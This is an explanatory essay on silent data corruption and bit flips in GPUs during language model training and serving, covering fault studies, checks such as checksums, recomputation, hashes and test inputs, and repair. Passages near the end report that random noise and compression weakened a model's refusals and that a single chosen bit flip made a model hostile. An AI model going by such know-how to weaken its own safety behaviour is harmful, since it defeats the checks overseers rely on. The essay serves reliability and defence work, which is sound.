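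In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 faulty GPUs from the same company. One of them multiplied matrices wrongly only when the input numbers fell within certain ranges. Error counters, clock speeds and temperatures looked the same as on healthy chips. When the researchers replayed the work that had exposed the faults, some GPUs gave wrong results every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Adding monitoring code made the errors less frequent on two of the chips, probably because it changed the timing.

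### Testing again in service

Since faults can appear late, operators keep testing. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure at one cloud provider. The manufacturer tests the chips, and another round of tests follows assembly. In the data centre, each new machine goes through stress tests of its computing units and communication links. It then does a short training run, whose results must exactly match stored correct values. The provider repeats the tests whenever a customer returns a machine.

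At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues recorded when each confirmed fault first appeared. Tests before deployment caught 25% of them. Another 25% appeared within the first two months of use, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. These percentages come from a few dozen GPUs at most, but they suggest that most faulty chips had passed the tests before deployment.

Some of those chips may have had a fault from the first day, but one so rare that it took a year to show. In the two-term formula for risk, such a fault belongs to M, which covers the faults that a check misses, while a fault that develops later belongs to L. Zheng and colleagues think ageing is more likely, because error rates usually rose once a chip began to fail. The vendor's analysis also suggested that long periods of intense calculation gradually change the electrical resistance of the circuits. Repeated testing can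 help in either case.

How quickly it helps depends on the interval between tests and on how good they are. Suppose that an operator tests each machine every T days, and that each test finds a given fault with probability d. A new fault waits T/2 days on average for the first test. The operator then needs (1 − d)/d further tests on average, so the fault stays in service for

T/2 + T × (1 − d)/d

days. With monthly tests that never miss, the average is 15 days. If each test has only a one in four chance of finding the fault, it is 105 days.

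A one-in-four chance of detection is realistic for faults that are hard to catch. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, on eight machines with known faults, and the tests identified two. Earlier work at ByteDance had put the detection rate at about 70%. Lei and colleagues think their rate is lower because the company had already screened these machines and certified them healthy, which left only faults that were harder to detect.

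The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that each test run has an independent chance of catching the fault. If a test never uses the numbers that trigger a fault, repeating it will not expose the fault. Restarting a machine can hide a fault. One GPU at ByteDance passed every offline test right after a restart, but the fault came back a month later.

### Errors during the training of Llama 3 and Gemini

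An operator can't run these tests while a customer is using the machine, and training a large model can take months. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that Meta trained Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 GPUs over 54 days, with a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. Ma and colleagues report that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in this period to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

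Lei and colleagues built a program called AEGIS that checks calculations while training continues. Over 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a single GPU would average more than 200 years between incidents, but a cluster of 10,000 would have one about every eight days, close to Google's estimate.

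Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. Meta's figure counts interruptions, so it may leave out errors that nobody noticed. If one error in six was also visible at Meta, its six interruptions would imply about 36 errors. This estimate is rough because it rests on three cases at another company with different hardware.

ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs as it found them. AEGIS recorded 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second.

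Every GPU that AEGIS identified made errors again later, so none of the 18 incidents looks like a single particle strike on a healthy chip. Because AEGIS could also have detected a strike of that kind, this is fairly good evidence that cosmic rays cause few of the wrong calculations in such clusters.

### Training a model on machines known to be faulty

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed the cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption, and 15 that had passed. Some of the faulty machines had been healthy at first and started failing the tests only after being used for training.

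Two training runs usually differ slightly even on healthy machines. Computers round their results, so a sum can depend on the order a chip adds the numbers in, and that order can vary. Ma and colleagues used a compiler that fixes the order of every instruction. They confirmed that all the healthy machines then gave exactly the same results, so any difference on a faulty machine had to come from its hardware. They paired each faulty machine with a healthy one, trained identical models on both at the same time, and compared them at three levels.

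At the first level, the researchers tested individual calculations. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. After each part, the researchers compared the two machines' numbers and replaced the faulty machine's with the correct ones, so that errors could not build up. Three machines made no errors in this test. The worst got 2.9% of the numbers wrong in one type of calculation. Errors came in bursts. In the most extreme case, the wrong values were off by an average of nearly 10 trillion times the correct value.

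At the second level, the researchers looked at whole training steps. Each step computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Errors could now spread within a step, but the researchers copied the healthy machine's weights onto the faulty one after each step so that errors would not carry over to the next. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the correct gradient's size, and on nine of the 15 machines it never exceeded about 1%.

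Finally, Ma and colleagues let the faulty machines train for 2,500 steps without correction. The loss stayed indistinguishable from that of the healthy machines, but the weights moved steadily away from the healthy machines' weights. One machine matched its healthy partner exactly for 450 steps before its weights began to drift. Machines that made many errors drifted about as fast as those that made few. Ma and colleagues concluded that even a small error can push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the optimization problem then drives the paths apart.

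Training that takes a different path doesn't necessarily produce a worse model. To see whether quality suffered, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an already trained model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions (fine-tuning is further training for a particular task). The table shows results for some of the machines on CosmosQA, a reading test.

| Machine | Wrong values in attention (first level) | Largest gradient error (second level) | CosmosQA score after fine-tuning |
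|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | none | 90.8% |
| No. 3 | none | almost 0 | 90.8% |
| No. 6 | 2 in a billion | 0.4% | 0% |
| No. 10 | 5 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| No. 11 | 29 in 1,000 | 5.1% | 90.6% |

Machine 11 made the most errors but still produced a good model. Machine 6 made very few, but its loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the model then got every question wrong and also scored zero on a second reading test. Mistral 7B had scored 56% on CosmosQA before fine-tuning, and guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. The loss also jumped on machines 4 and 7, but early enough for further training to repair the damage.

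A machine's error rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm its errors do, which depends more on when they occur and how stable training is at the time. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, another study of faulty hardware, also found that the damage correlated strongly with the stability of training.

A model that scores zero would fail any check before release. The other models were nearly as accurate as those trained on healthy machines. On five of the six tests, they disagreed with the healthy machine's model no more often than a model trained on the same data in a different order did. On the sixth, a science test, the worst disagreed on 21% of questions, compared with 15% for the model trained in a different order.

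### Damage that barely shows in the loss

Real faulty machines are scarce, and researchers can't choose where the errors occur. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected errors into two small language models. In 1% of training steps, they picked 100,000 numbers in one part of the model and flipped four random bits in each.

The effect depended heavily on where the errors were. Attention calculates a query, a key and a value for each word. It compares the word's query with the keys of other words to set how much weight each one gets, then mixes their values in those proportions. Errors in the values made the loss jump, but the effect faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys hardly moved the loss at the time, but left it furthest from normal at the end of training.

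Attention turns its comparisons into proportions that add up to 1, so even a hugely wrong query can only change how the proportions divide among the words. The output stays at a normal size, and a monitor that checks for extreme numbers doesn't detect the error. But the model has drawn its information from the wrong words, and it learns from the result.

Tyagi and colleagues studied faults that stay in a chip. They simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, recorded more than 6,000 patterns of error, and replayed such patterns in 7,664 complete training runs of two GPT-2 models. Depending on the model and the number format, between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of normal. Perplexity is a measure of prediction error that rises with the loss. The other runs crashed or produced a model with a clearly different perplexity. Looking at how the loss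 behaved during training, Tyagi and colleagues distinguished four patterns:

| Pattern | What the loss shows | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Spike and recover | occasional jumps, then normal | predictions return to near normal |
| Spike and degrade | frequent jumps, then a steady rise | the model almost stops learning |
| Silent degradation | no jumps, but the loss settles too high | a worse model |
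| Gradual drift | looks normal | the weights move steadily away from those of a healthy run |

Models in the "gradual drift" group and models that had spiked and recovered had near-normal perplexity but scored lower than healthy models on two tests of language understanding. Someone who watched only the loss would have judged both groups healthy.

Most real faults are probably milder than this. Tyagi and colleagues found no measurable effect on perplexity when errors occurred in 1% of training steps or fewer, but they found harm at 5% and above. Large clusters also average gradients across GPUs, so an error in one GPU's weight gradients shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs. A large enough error can still dominate the average.

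In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped one bit at a time in the inputs to matrix multiplications. Computers store each of these numbers as a sign, a fraction and an exponent, which gives the power of two that multiplies the fraction. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss.

Faulty hardware can reverse a sign, as a faulty line of code did to the reward at OpenAI, but the result for hardware is reassuring. Lei and colleagues repeated one multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU, and one of the wrong answers was a large number that should have been negative but came out positive. Such an error changes one of the vast quantity of numbers used in training, whereas the code at OpenAI reversed the score at every step of the run. To have the same effect, a chip would have to make the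 same mistake in the same place throughout the run.

### Checking a multiplication by its sums

Most of the work in training a language model is matrix multiplication, for which engineers have had an inexpensive check since the 1980s. Suppose that a chip multiplies two matrices, A and B, to get C. Adding up each row of C should give the same totals as multiplying A by the row totals of B. In symbols, with **1** standing for a column of ones,

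C**1** = A(B**1**)

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these totals also gives 41 and 93. If the chip returns 51 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 94 and the check fails. For matrices with n rows and columns, the multiplication takes about n³ steps and the check only about n², so the check adds little work when n is in the thousands.

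Ma and colleagues added this check to their training runs. It detected errors frequently on only one of the faulty machines and found few or none on the others. They suggested three explanations. The errors may have been too small to exceed the allowance for rounding. The check slowed the chips, which may have made errors rarer. Some errors may have occurred outside matrix multiplication, where the check does not apply.

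Rounding is a serious obstacle because language models usually train in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so the two totals differ even on a healthy chip. The standard formula for the allowed difference requires the number of terms in each sum, multiplied by the rounding unit, to be at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms in bfloat16, the product is 32. Ma and colleagues had to switch to float32, a more precise format, because the check raised false alarms on healthy machines in bfloat16.

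Lei and colleagues' AEGIS avoids this problem by taking its totals before rounding. The GPU adds up the products in float32 and rounds the answer to bfloat16 only at the end. AEGIS also sets the allowance from differences recently measured in training, whereas Ma and colleagues used a theoretical limit. In tests with injected errors, checks using totals taken after rounding reached a similar detection rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

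AEGIS uses a similar rule for attention. Since the proportions for each word add up to 1, two sets of gradients must have the same column totals, and comparing those totals checks several calculations at once. Checks based on sums can work in practice. They produced six of the 18 detections at ByteDance, including warnings about unusual values, while the other 12 came from doing a calculation twice.

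### Doing selected calculations twice

Repeating every calculation would roughly double the computation needed for training, so developers look for calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the two versions, and if they differ, something has gone wrong. All of AEGIS's checks together slowed training at ByteDance by only 0.86%, partly because it applied the checks on sums to just a sample of calculations.

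This comparison does not depend on the cause of the error. In one case it exposed a single flipped memory bit that the GPU's error correction had failed to report. In another, the cause was a bug in the training software, which had written data to the wrong place.

Altenbernd and colleagues repeat only the training steps that look harmful. Their program measures how much each step changes the weights and, if the size of the change jumps abnormally, repeats the step with the same data. A healthy machine should produce the same jump again, while a faulty one will probably give a different result. They tested this on one GPU with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In the smallest model, injected errors raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating the suspicious steps brought it back to 3.50. Watching for jumps added about 1% to the running time. Without this protection, each injected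 fault had set training back by about 30 to 40 steps.

Xia and colleagues always calculate queries and keys twice, because errors in them cause no such jump. If the fingerprints differ, the program discards the gradients and repeats the whole step. Two measures that need less computation cover the rest. One compares the GPUs to check whether the signal in any of them has grown abnormally.

The other concerns gradients, which are mostly tiny numbers. The high bits of their exponents are often 0, and a flip from 0 to 1 makes the number enormous. The program multiplies all gradients by 32,768, which turns more of these bits into 1s, so that a flip is more likely to shrink the number than to enlarge it. It divides the gradients by the same factor before changing the weights.

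The whole package added 1.65% to the training time of a Llama model with a billion parameters and 6.76% to that of a smaller Qwen model. In the mildest test, where each fault corrupted ten numbers, the perplexity of the unprotected Llama model rose by 4.04, and the package removed nearly all of that increase. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training broke down completely, while the protected model finished with a perplexity only 0.17 above normal.

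Repeating calculations accounts for only part of the improvement. In the mild test, calculating queries and keys twice reduced the increase in perplexity only from 4.04 to 4.00, while multiplying the gradients, with no other protection, reduced it to 0.07. In the severe test, multiplying the gradients failed on its own, and only the full combination worked well.

Both of these experiments also switched off the injected errors during the repeat, whereas a real faulty chip may go wrong again. Repetition still works against chips that err only occasionally, as those at ByteDance did. But Meta's core returned 0 for 1.1 to the power 53 every time, so a second attempt would have given the same wrong answer. Two attempts on one chip can fail from the same cause, as can two flight computers running the same software.

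The remedy is to repeat the work on another chip. After a suspicious event, Zheng and colleagues' program SDCHunter splits the cluster in half and runs both halves on the same data from the last saved version of the model. Healthy halves produce identical fingerprints. If the fingerprints differ and it is unclear which half is wrong, comparison with a third set of machines can identify it. The program replays fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes within an hour without the suspect machines. Engineers then find the faulty GPU in less than another hour.

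Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter identified every confirmed faulty GPU, compared with 30% for standard hardware tools and 25% for watching the loss and gradients. This comparison favours SDCHunter, because a faulty GPU that it missed might never have been counted. In tests with injected errors, it found 91%. SDCHunter starts only when something looks wrong, but 15 of the 18 incidents that AEGIS found at ByteDance had caused no visible failure. The two programs therefore work best together, with AEGIS detecting errors and SDCHunter finding the chip responsible.

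### Accuracy and values

These experiments all measured loss, perplexity, test scores, agreement between models or the distance between their weights. None examined whether a model's values had changed, for instance whether it had become more willing to deceive people or help with an attack. A model can answer reading questions equally well with good or bad intentions, so normal scores are weak evidence that its values are unchanged.

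Random hardware errors seem unlikely to change a model's values much because, unlike retraining, they do not push the weights in a coordinated direction. The drift Ma and colleagues observed also resembled the effect of shuffling the training data, which developers accept in every run. Still, the models from most of the faulty machines answered about 5% of CosmosQA questions differently from the healthy model, despite scoring almost the same. Nobody has checked whether similar differences extend to questions about conduct.

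Developers test a model's conduct after training, so they test the model that any faulty chips helped produce. Those tests would probably reveal a change for the worse if it appeared often. But bits in the finished model's stored weights can flip after the tests.

The method of Ma and colleagues would suit an experiment on whether faulty machines change a model's values. Researchers could take two models trained identically, one on a healthy machine and one on a faulty machine, ask both the same questions about conduct, and compare the differences in their answers with those produced by reshuffling the data. The 3/n rule would still limit how rare a change they could rule out.

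## Flipped bits in a finished language model

A finished language model is a file of numbers called weights. To run it, an operator copies the file into the memory of one or more GPUs, where it may stay for weeks while the model answers requests. Nothing rewrites the weights during that time, so a flipped bit stays flipped until something repairs it or someone reloads the file. The harm depends mostly on which bit of which weight flipped.

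### One weight and its sixteen bits

Many models store their weights in bfloat16, which gives each number 16 bits: one for the sign s, eight for the exponent e and seven for the fraction f. The value is

(−1)^s × (1 + f/128) × 2^(e − 127)

A typical weight might be 0.02. The nearest number that bfloat16 can store is about 0.02002, which has s = 0, e = 121 and f = 36, or 0 01111001 0100100 in binary. The table shows how flipping a bit changes this number.

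| Bit that flips | Effect | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | reverses the weight | −0.0200 |
| Highest exponent bit | multiplies by 2^128 | about 7 × 10^36 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | divides by 2^64 | almost 0 |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | multiplies by 16 | 0.32 |
| Lowest exponent bit | halves the weight | 0.0100 |
| Highest fraction bit | adds 0.0078 | 0.0278 |
| Lowest fraction bit | adds 0.0001 | 0.0201 |

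Fifteen of the sixteen possible flips leave the weight between −0.02 and 0.32, a normal range for a weight. The sixteenth produces a number so large that anything the model adds to it is negligible by comparison.

Other formats limit the damage. The older float16 format has only five exponent bits, so the same flip would turn 0.02 into about 1,300. Many operators compress weights to 8-bit integers, where no flip can take a weight outside the format's 256 values. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) found that, as expected, models recovered best from flips in integers, then in float16, then in float32, and worst in bfloat16.

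### Why no bit stores the sign of the goal

The LessWrong discussion was about programs whose goal has a sign. If a stored bit determines whether a program picks the highest-scoring plan or the lowest, flipping that bit would reverse the program's choices and leave its knowledge and planning ability intact. A model still learning from a reward has a similar weakness. If a flip put a minus sign on the reward, every later training step would push the weights in the wrong direction.

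A finished language model has no such bit. The reward calculation no longer runs. To choose each token, the model multiplies numbers by a series of weight matrices to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Anything like a goal comes from the combined effect of billions of weights.

Reversing the sign of one weight has little effect on such a calculation. Suppose one number inside the model is the sum of 4,096 products of similar size with random signs. The sum is typically about 64 times as large as one product (64 is the square root of 4,096). Reversing the sign of one weight changes the sum by twice one product, or about 3%, and that sum is one of thousands in its layer.

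Reversing the sign of every weight in the last layer would come closest to negating the whole model. In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, this would take about half a billion bit flips. The least likely token would become the most likely, so the model would produce gibberish instead of pursuing the opposite goal.

Safety behaviour depends more on some parts of a model than on others, but each of those parts contains millions of weights. In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers copied weight matrices from models trained to refuse harmful requests into versions without that training. Copying the feed-forward matrices transferred at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention matrices. The copied parts also interacted, so adding another one sometimes made the model refuse less often.

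Some stored numbers also affect more than one weight. In a compressed model, each scale factor multiplies a whole group of weights, so a flipped bit in a scale factor can distort the whole group. Distorting one group is still far from reversing the model's goal, and the structure of these models makes a clean reversal by a random flip very unlikely. Experiments are needed to determine whether a flip can cause other kinds of serious damage.

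### What random flips do to general ability

Huang and colleagues tested three models from Microsoft, DeepSeek and Google, with about 4 to 9 billion weights, on 13 tasks. They ran ten trials per question, each time flipping one random bit in either a weight or an intermediate result. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5 points on mathematics and programming.

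A single bit position seems to explain much of this loss. Microsoft's Phi model answered 84.0% of the questions in one reading test correctly. When a flip hit the highest exponent bit of an intermediate result, accuracy fell to 62.8%, while for flips in other positions it was between 80.5% and 92.9%. A random flip hits the highest exponent bit one time in 16, so that bit alone would lower average accuracy by a sixteenth of the 21-point loss, or 1.3 points. Huang and colleagues measured the same average loss for random flips at that stage of the calculation.

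Two flips in the same weight did more harm than one. Phi averaged 65.5% over the 13 tasks with no flips, 64.0% after one and 61.9% after two. Models that use only some of their weights for each request were harmed less, since a flip in an unused weight has no effect. But one error in the small part of such a model that chooses which weights to use can cause a severe loss of performance.

These averages could hide rare disasters. To look for them directly, Liu and Chen (*Rotated Robustness*, 2026) took OPT-125M, a small model with 125 million weights, stored most of its weights as 8-bit integers, and flipped 3 in every 10,000 of those bits at random. Given the model's dimensions, that is about 200,000 flips per trial. In most of the 500 trials, perplexity stayed close to normal. In 26 of them (5.2%), the model broke down, with perplexity above 100 and as high as 6,442.

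Liu and Chen traced some of the breakdowns and found single flips that could each cause one. The damaged weights all multiplied the same internal signal, which reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. If each of the 26 breakdowns came from a single flip, the chance that any given flip causes a breakdown is about 0.053 / 200,000, or 1 in 4 million.

The flip rate in this test is far above any natural rate. At that rate, a GPU with 80 GB of memory would contain about 190 million wrong bits. Altenbernd and colleagues describe silent corruption as relatively infrequent in practice but give no figure. The ByteDance record gives a rough indication. In their account of 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training, Lei and colleagues mention one flipped memory bit that error correction failed to report, though their program AEGIS would have missed flips in data it did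 not check.

Suppose, pessimistically, that one uncorrected flip a day hit a model's weights and nobody reloaded it for a year. If each flip had a 1 in 4 million chance of causing a breakdown, the chance of one over the year would be about 1 in 10,000. A company running 10,000 copies would then expect about one breakdown a year. This estimate may be much too low for a model in bfloat16, where one flip in 16 creates an enormous number.

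Faulty circuits can also do more than flip single bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million computing hours to simulate defects in a GPU's logic, and found that most of the resulting bit errors changed more than one bit of a number.

### One flip that reaches many users

Many services put the same instructions, called a system prompt, in front of every user's request. The server processes these instructions once, keeps the resulting keys and values in a cache in GPU memory, and reuses them for every later request. A flipped bit in a shared part of this cache can therefore affect every user.

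Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, an open model. They chose 30 random positions in the cached values and flipped either the highest fraction bit or the sign bit. They compared the model's answers before and after the flip. The table covers fraction-bit flips on questions the model had originally answered correctly.

| Task | Answers that changed | Changed answers that were wrong | All answers that became wrong |
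|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 2.3% | 0.29% |
| Multiple choice | 64% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 59% | 0.31% |

The flip often changed programs but seldom broke them, presumably because many different programs can do the same job. A trivia answer is only a few words long, so a change usually means a different answer. The automatic marking also counted some misspelt or reworded answers as wrong. After reading the answers themselves, Yamamoto and Matsuura put the share for trivia at 47%. Flipping the sign bit gave nearly the same results as flipping the fraction bit, so reversing the sign of a single stored number was no worse than changing its size by a quarter to a half.

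The harm from flipped bits fell almost entirely on questions where the model was already unreliable. Yamamoto and Matsuura asked each question 16 times with no bits flipped. The model got at least one of the 16 answers wrong on 11% of the trivia questions, and all the harm in trivia fell on those questions. The wrong answers therefore looked like the model's ordinary mistakes, and someone watching the output would probably not suspect a hardware fault.

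Flips of the highest exponent bit were much easier to notice. At two of the three positions tested, they made the model's answers incoherent.

### Do models still refuse after a fault?

Few researchers have tested safety behaviour under random faults. *RangeGuard* (2026) notes that reliability analysis of language models is recent, and most of that work measures accuracy.

Yamamoto and Matsuura ran a small test of refusals. The system prompt told the model to decline requests for medical advice, and the test used 89 requests that it had properly refused. Flips of the fraction bit changed the wording of 17% of the refusals, but only 12 of 2,670 trials (0.45%) led to a forbidden medical claim. All 12 came from two requests, and in each case the model began by refusing and then gave advice anyway, for example by linking a stiff neck to the user's pillow.

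That failure is mild, but 30 positions are too few to rule out a rare, much worse one. By the 3/n rule, up to one position in ten could behave differently from all those tested.

*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test that used random noise instead of flipped bits. The test disturbed Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, in several ways. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers to a standard set of harmful requests, according to one automatic judge, and its average score on 11 tests of general ability.

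| Version of the model | Harmful answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 67.8% |
| Weak noise in all weights | 14.7% | 64.9% |
| Strong noise in all weights | 16.7% | 59.9% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 21.0% | 65.3% |

Noise made the model both less safe and less capable. It weakened the model's refusals without reversing them, since the model still gave harmful answers to fewer than one in five requests. A second judge found a larger effect, with harmful answers rising from 8.3% to 22.3% under strong noise. The compression result in the last row is more troubling for anyone who relies on accuracy tests, because harmful answers nearly doubled while general ability fell by only 2.5 points.

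Deliberately chosen bit flips can have far larger effects than random ones. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that a single chosen flip led a model to give hostile replies, whereas 15 random flips caused only isolated changes. The hostile model's accuracy also collapsed, so it was not a competent agent with a reversed goal.

### How error-correcting memory repairs a flip

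The first protection works inside the memory itself. The simplest version is a Hamming code, which stores four bits of data in seven positions. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. Each check bit belongs to a group, and the memory sets it so that the group contains an even number of 1s:

- group 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7;
- group 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7;
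- group 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

Suppose that the data are 1, 0, 1, 1 and that a particle then flips position 6.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the flip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |

When the memory reads the data back, group 1 still has two 1s, so it passes. Group 2 now has three and group 4 has one, so both fail. Adding the numbers of the failed groups gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the flip, and the memory changes that bit back. This works because every position belongs to exactly the groups whose numbers add up to it.

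This code cannot correct two flips. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, groups 1 and 4 fail, and the memory changes position 5, which was correct. Adding an eighth bit that makes the total number of 1s even lets the memory detect two flips. After one flip the total is odd, and the memory repairs it. After two flips the total is even but some groups fail, so the memory raises an error instead of attempting a repair. Three flips make the total odd again, so the memory can still treat them as one.

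Real memory applies the same idea to longer blocks, which need proportionally fewer check bits. Some cloud providers nevertheless leave error correction off by default on certain GPUs, according to Yamamoto and Matsuura, because it takes up memory and slows the chip. Error correction also cannot help if a faulty circuit calculates a wrong number, because it only preserves the number that was stored.

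Stronger codes can tolerate far more damage. *SANAI* (2026) describes a code embedded in the weights themselves. A protected Llama model with 8 billion weights still answered 83.8% of the questions in a science test correctly after 6% of its bits were flipped at random. This flip rate is 200 times the one Liu and Chen used.

### Hashes of the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, and flipping any bit of the file changes about half of them. The chance that a random corruption leaves the hash unchanged is about 1 in 2^256, which is negligible.

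Developers calculate a hash of the model file they tested and store the hash somewhere safe. An operator who loads the model calculates the hash of the copy and compares the two hashes. If they match, the copy is identical to the tested file. This check catches damage during storage or copying, as well as loading the wrong model.

A hash calculated at loading cannot detect later flips, so the operator has to rehash the weights in GPU memory at intervals. The cached system prompt needs the same protection. Yamamoto and Matsuura calculated a checksum for each cached block and compared it before every use. This method caught all 120 injected flips, raised no false alarms and hardly slowed the server.

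Hashes detect only lasting changes. Xia and colleagues point out that a temporary error in a calculation can give a wrong result without changing anything in storage. The weights are correct before and after the error, so their hash still matches.

### Test inputs with known outputs

Another kind of check runs the model itself. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) feeds the model a fixed test input and compares the numbers it produces just before choosing a token with numbers stored from a healthy model. It uses these numbers because a small error may change them without changing the chosen token. The stored numbers take up less than a kilobyte.

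The team flipped 500,000 single bits, one at a time, in each of ten models. The detection rate depended on the length of the test input:

| Length of test input | Flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

The ranges cover the ten models, and the times assume a check with every request. A longer input uses more of the model's internal signals, so a damaged weight is more likely to change the result. With several flips at once, the detection rate was close to 100%.

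Most of the undetected flips were in the lowest bits of a weight and had no meaningful effect on perplexity, so Tahmasivand and colleagues regard them as safe. They are probably right about nearly all of these flips, since each one changes a weight very little, but perplexity does not measure how the model behaves.

A hash can detect every lasting change in the weights, whereas LM-Fix misses a few. But LM-Fix runs its test input through the chip and its caches, so it tests them too and can catch a chip that keeps calculating wrongly even when the weights are intact.

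Neither method reliably catches an error that occurs once, during a user's request. For that case, Huang and colleagues have the model generate the first token of its answer twice and start again if the two tokens differ. This caught 82% of the injected errors that would have lowered accuracy, and it delayed the first token by 3.4%. It missed most of the rest because they had damaged the cached text that both attempts used.

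### Restoring a clean copy

After a check fails, the simplest repair is to reload the file from a trusted copy and compare its hash. This can take a while for large models, so researchers have looked for quicker methods.

LM-Fix first clears the caches, in case the error is there. If the test still fails, it compares the output of each layer with a stored reference to find the damaged layer, then narrows the search to particular rows and columns of weights. Finally, it calculates the original values from spare data that takes up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer, more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model.

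*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) compares repair with and without a clean copy of the model. With a clean copy, the program runs both models on the same inputs, finds the layer where their internal signals diverge, and uses hashes to identify the damaged matrix. Replacing that matrix restored the original accuracy in every case.

Without a clean copy, the program could only find the most suspicious part of the model and switch it off. In one Llama model, the damage had cut the score on a test of general knowledge from 61% to 3.2%, and switching off the suspicious part brought it back to 51%. The researchers had chosen especially harmful flips for these tests, so random ones would usually do less damage. Switching off part of the model may also have removed other abilities or some of its refusals, so keeping a clean copy is the better plan.

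### How long a fault can act

The interval between checks limits how long a corrupted model stays in use. If a perfect check runs every T hours and a flip is equally likely at any moment, the corrupted model stays in use for T/2 hours on average and T hours at most. Suppose a service answers ten requests a second and a flip makes 3.8% of its answers wrong, as in the multiple-choice test above.

| Interval between checks | Average time in use after the flip | Answers given in that time | Wrong answers caused |
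|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 12 hours | 432,000 | about 16,400 |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 18,000 | about 680 |
| One minute | 30 seconds | 300 | about 11 |

A check that misses some flips needs a different calculation. LM-Fix uses the same test input every time, so a lasting flip that gets past it once will get past it again. Suppose that LM-Fix runs every minute and catches 91.1% of flips, its lowest rate with 200 tokens, and that the operator also checks a hash every hour. The average time is then

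0.911 × 0.5 + 0.089 × 30 ≈ 3.1 minutes

compared with 30 minutes for the hash alone. The few flips that LM-Fix misses account for most of the 3.1 minutes. If the operator checked the hash only once a day, the average would rise to more than an hour.

A short interval between tests may be enough when someone can correct mistakes later, but 30 seconds may be too long if a single action could be catastrophic. LM-Fix can also run after the model has written an answer but before the user receives it. Users would then receive no answers spoiled by a lasting flip that the test can detect, though each would wait slightly longer.

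### A match with the reference

All of these protections compare the model with a reference: the check bits that the memory calculated when it stored the data, the hash of the tested file, the recorded output or the clean copy. A match shows that the model has not changed since someone made the reference, but not that the model was safe at that time. If a faulty chip damages a model during training and the developers hash the finished file, the damaged model will pass later checks against that hash.

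In 2019, OpenAI trained a model with a reversed reward, and it answered every prompt with sexually explicit text. The model would have passed all of these checks because its weights were exactly those that the training program had produced. If a cosmic ray had then flipped one of its bits, an operator could have detected the flip within a minute and restored the clean copy, but that copy would still have answered every prompt with explicit text.

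## Configuration changes made after testing

A wrong setting can break a system even when every stored bit is correct. Operators keep changing settings, rule files, prompts and permissions long after the tests, because attackers change their methods, users complain and new hardware arrives. Gwern argued in 2020 that such changes cause a large share of the major failures at cloud companies. Several companies have since published detailed accounts of their own failures, describing what they had checked and what changed after those checks.

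### CrowdStrike: 21 fields and 20 values

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A fault there stops the whole machine, while a fault in an ordinary program usually stops only that program. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a new rule file that crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024).

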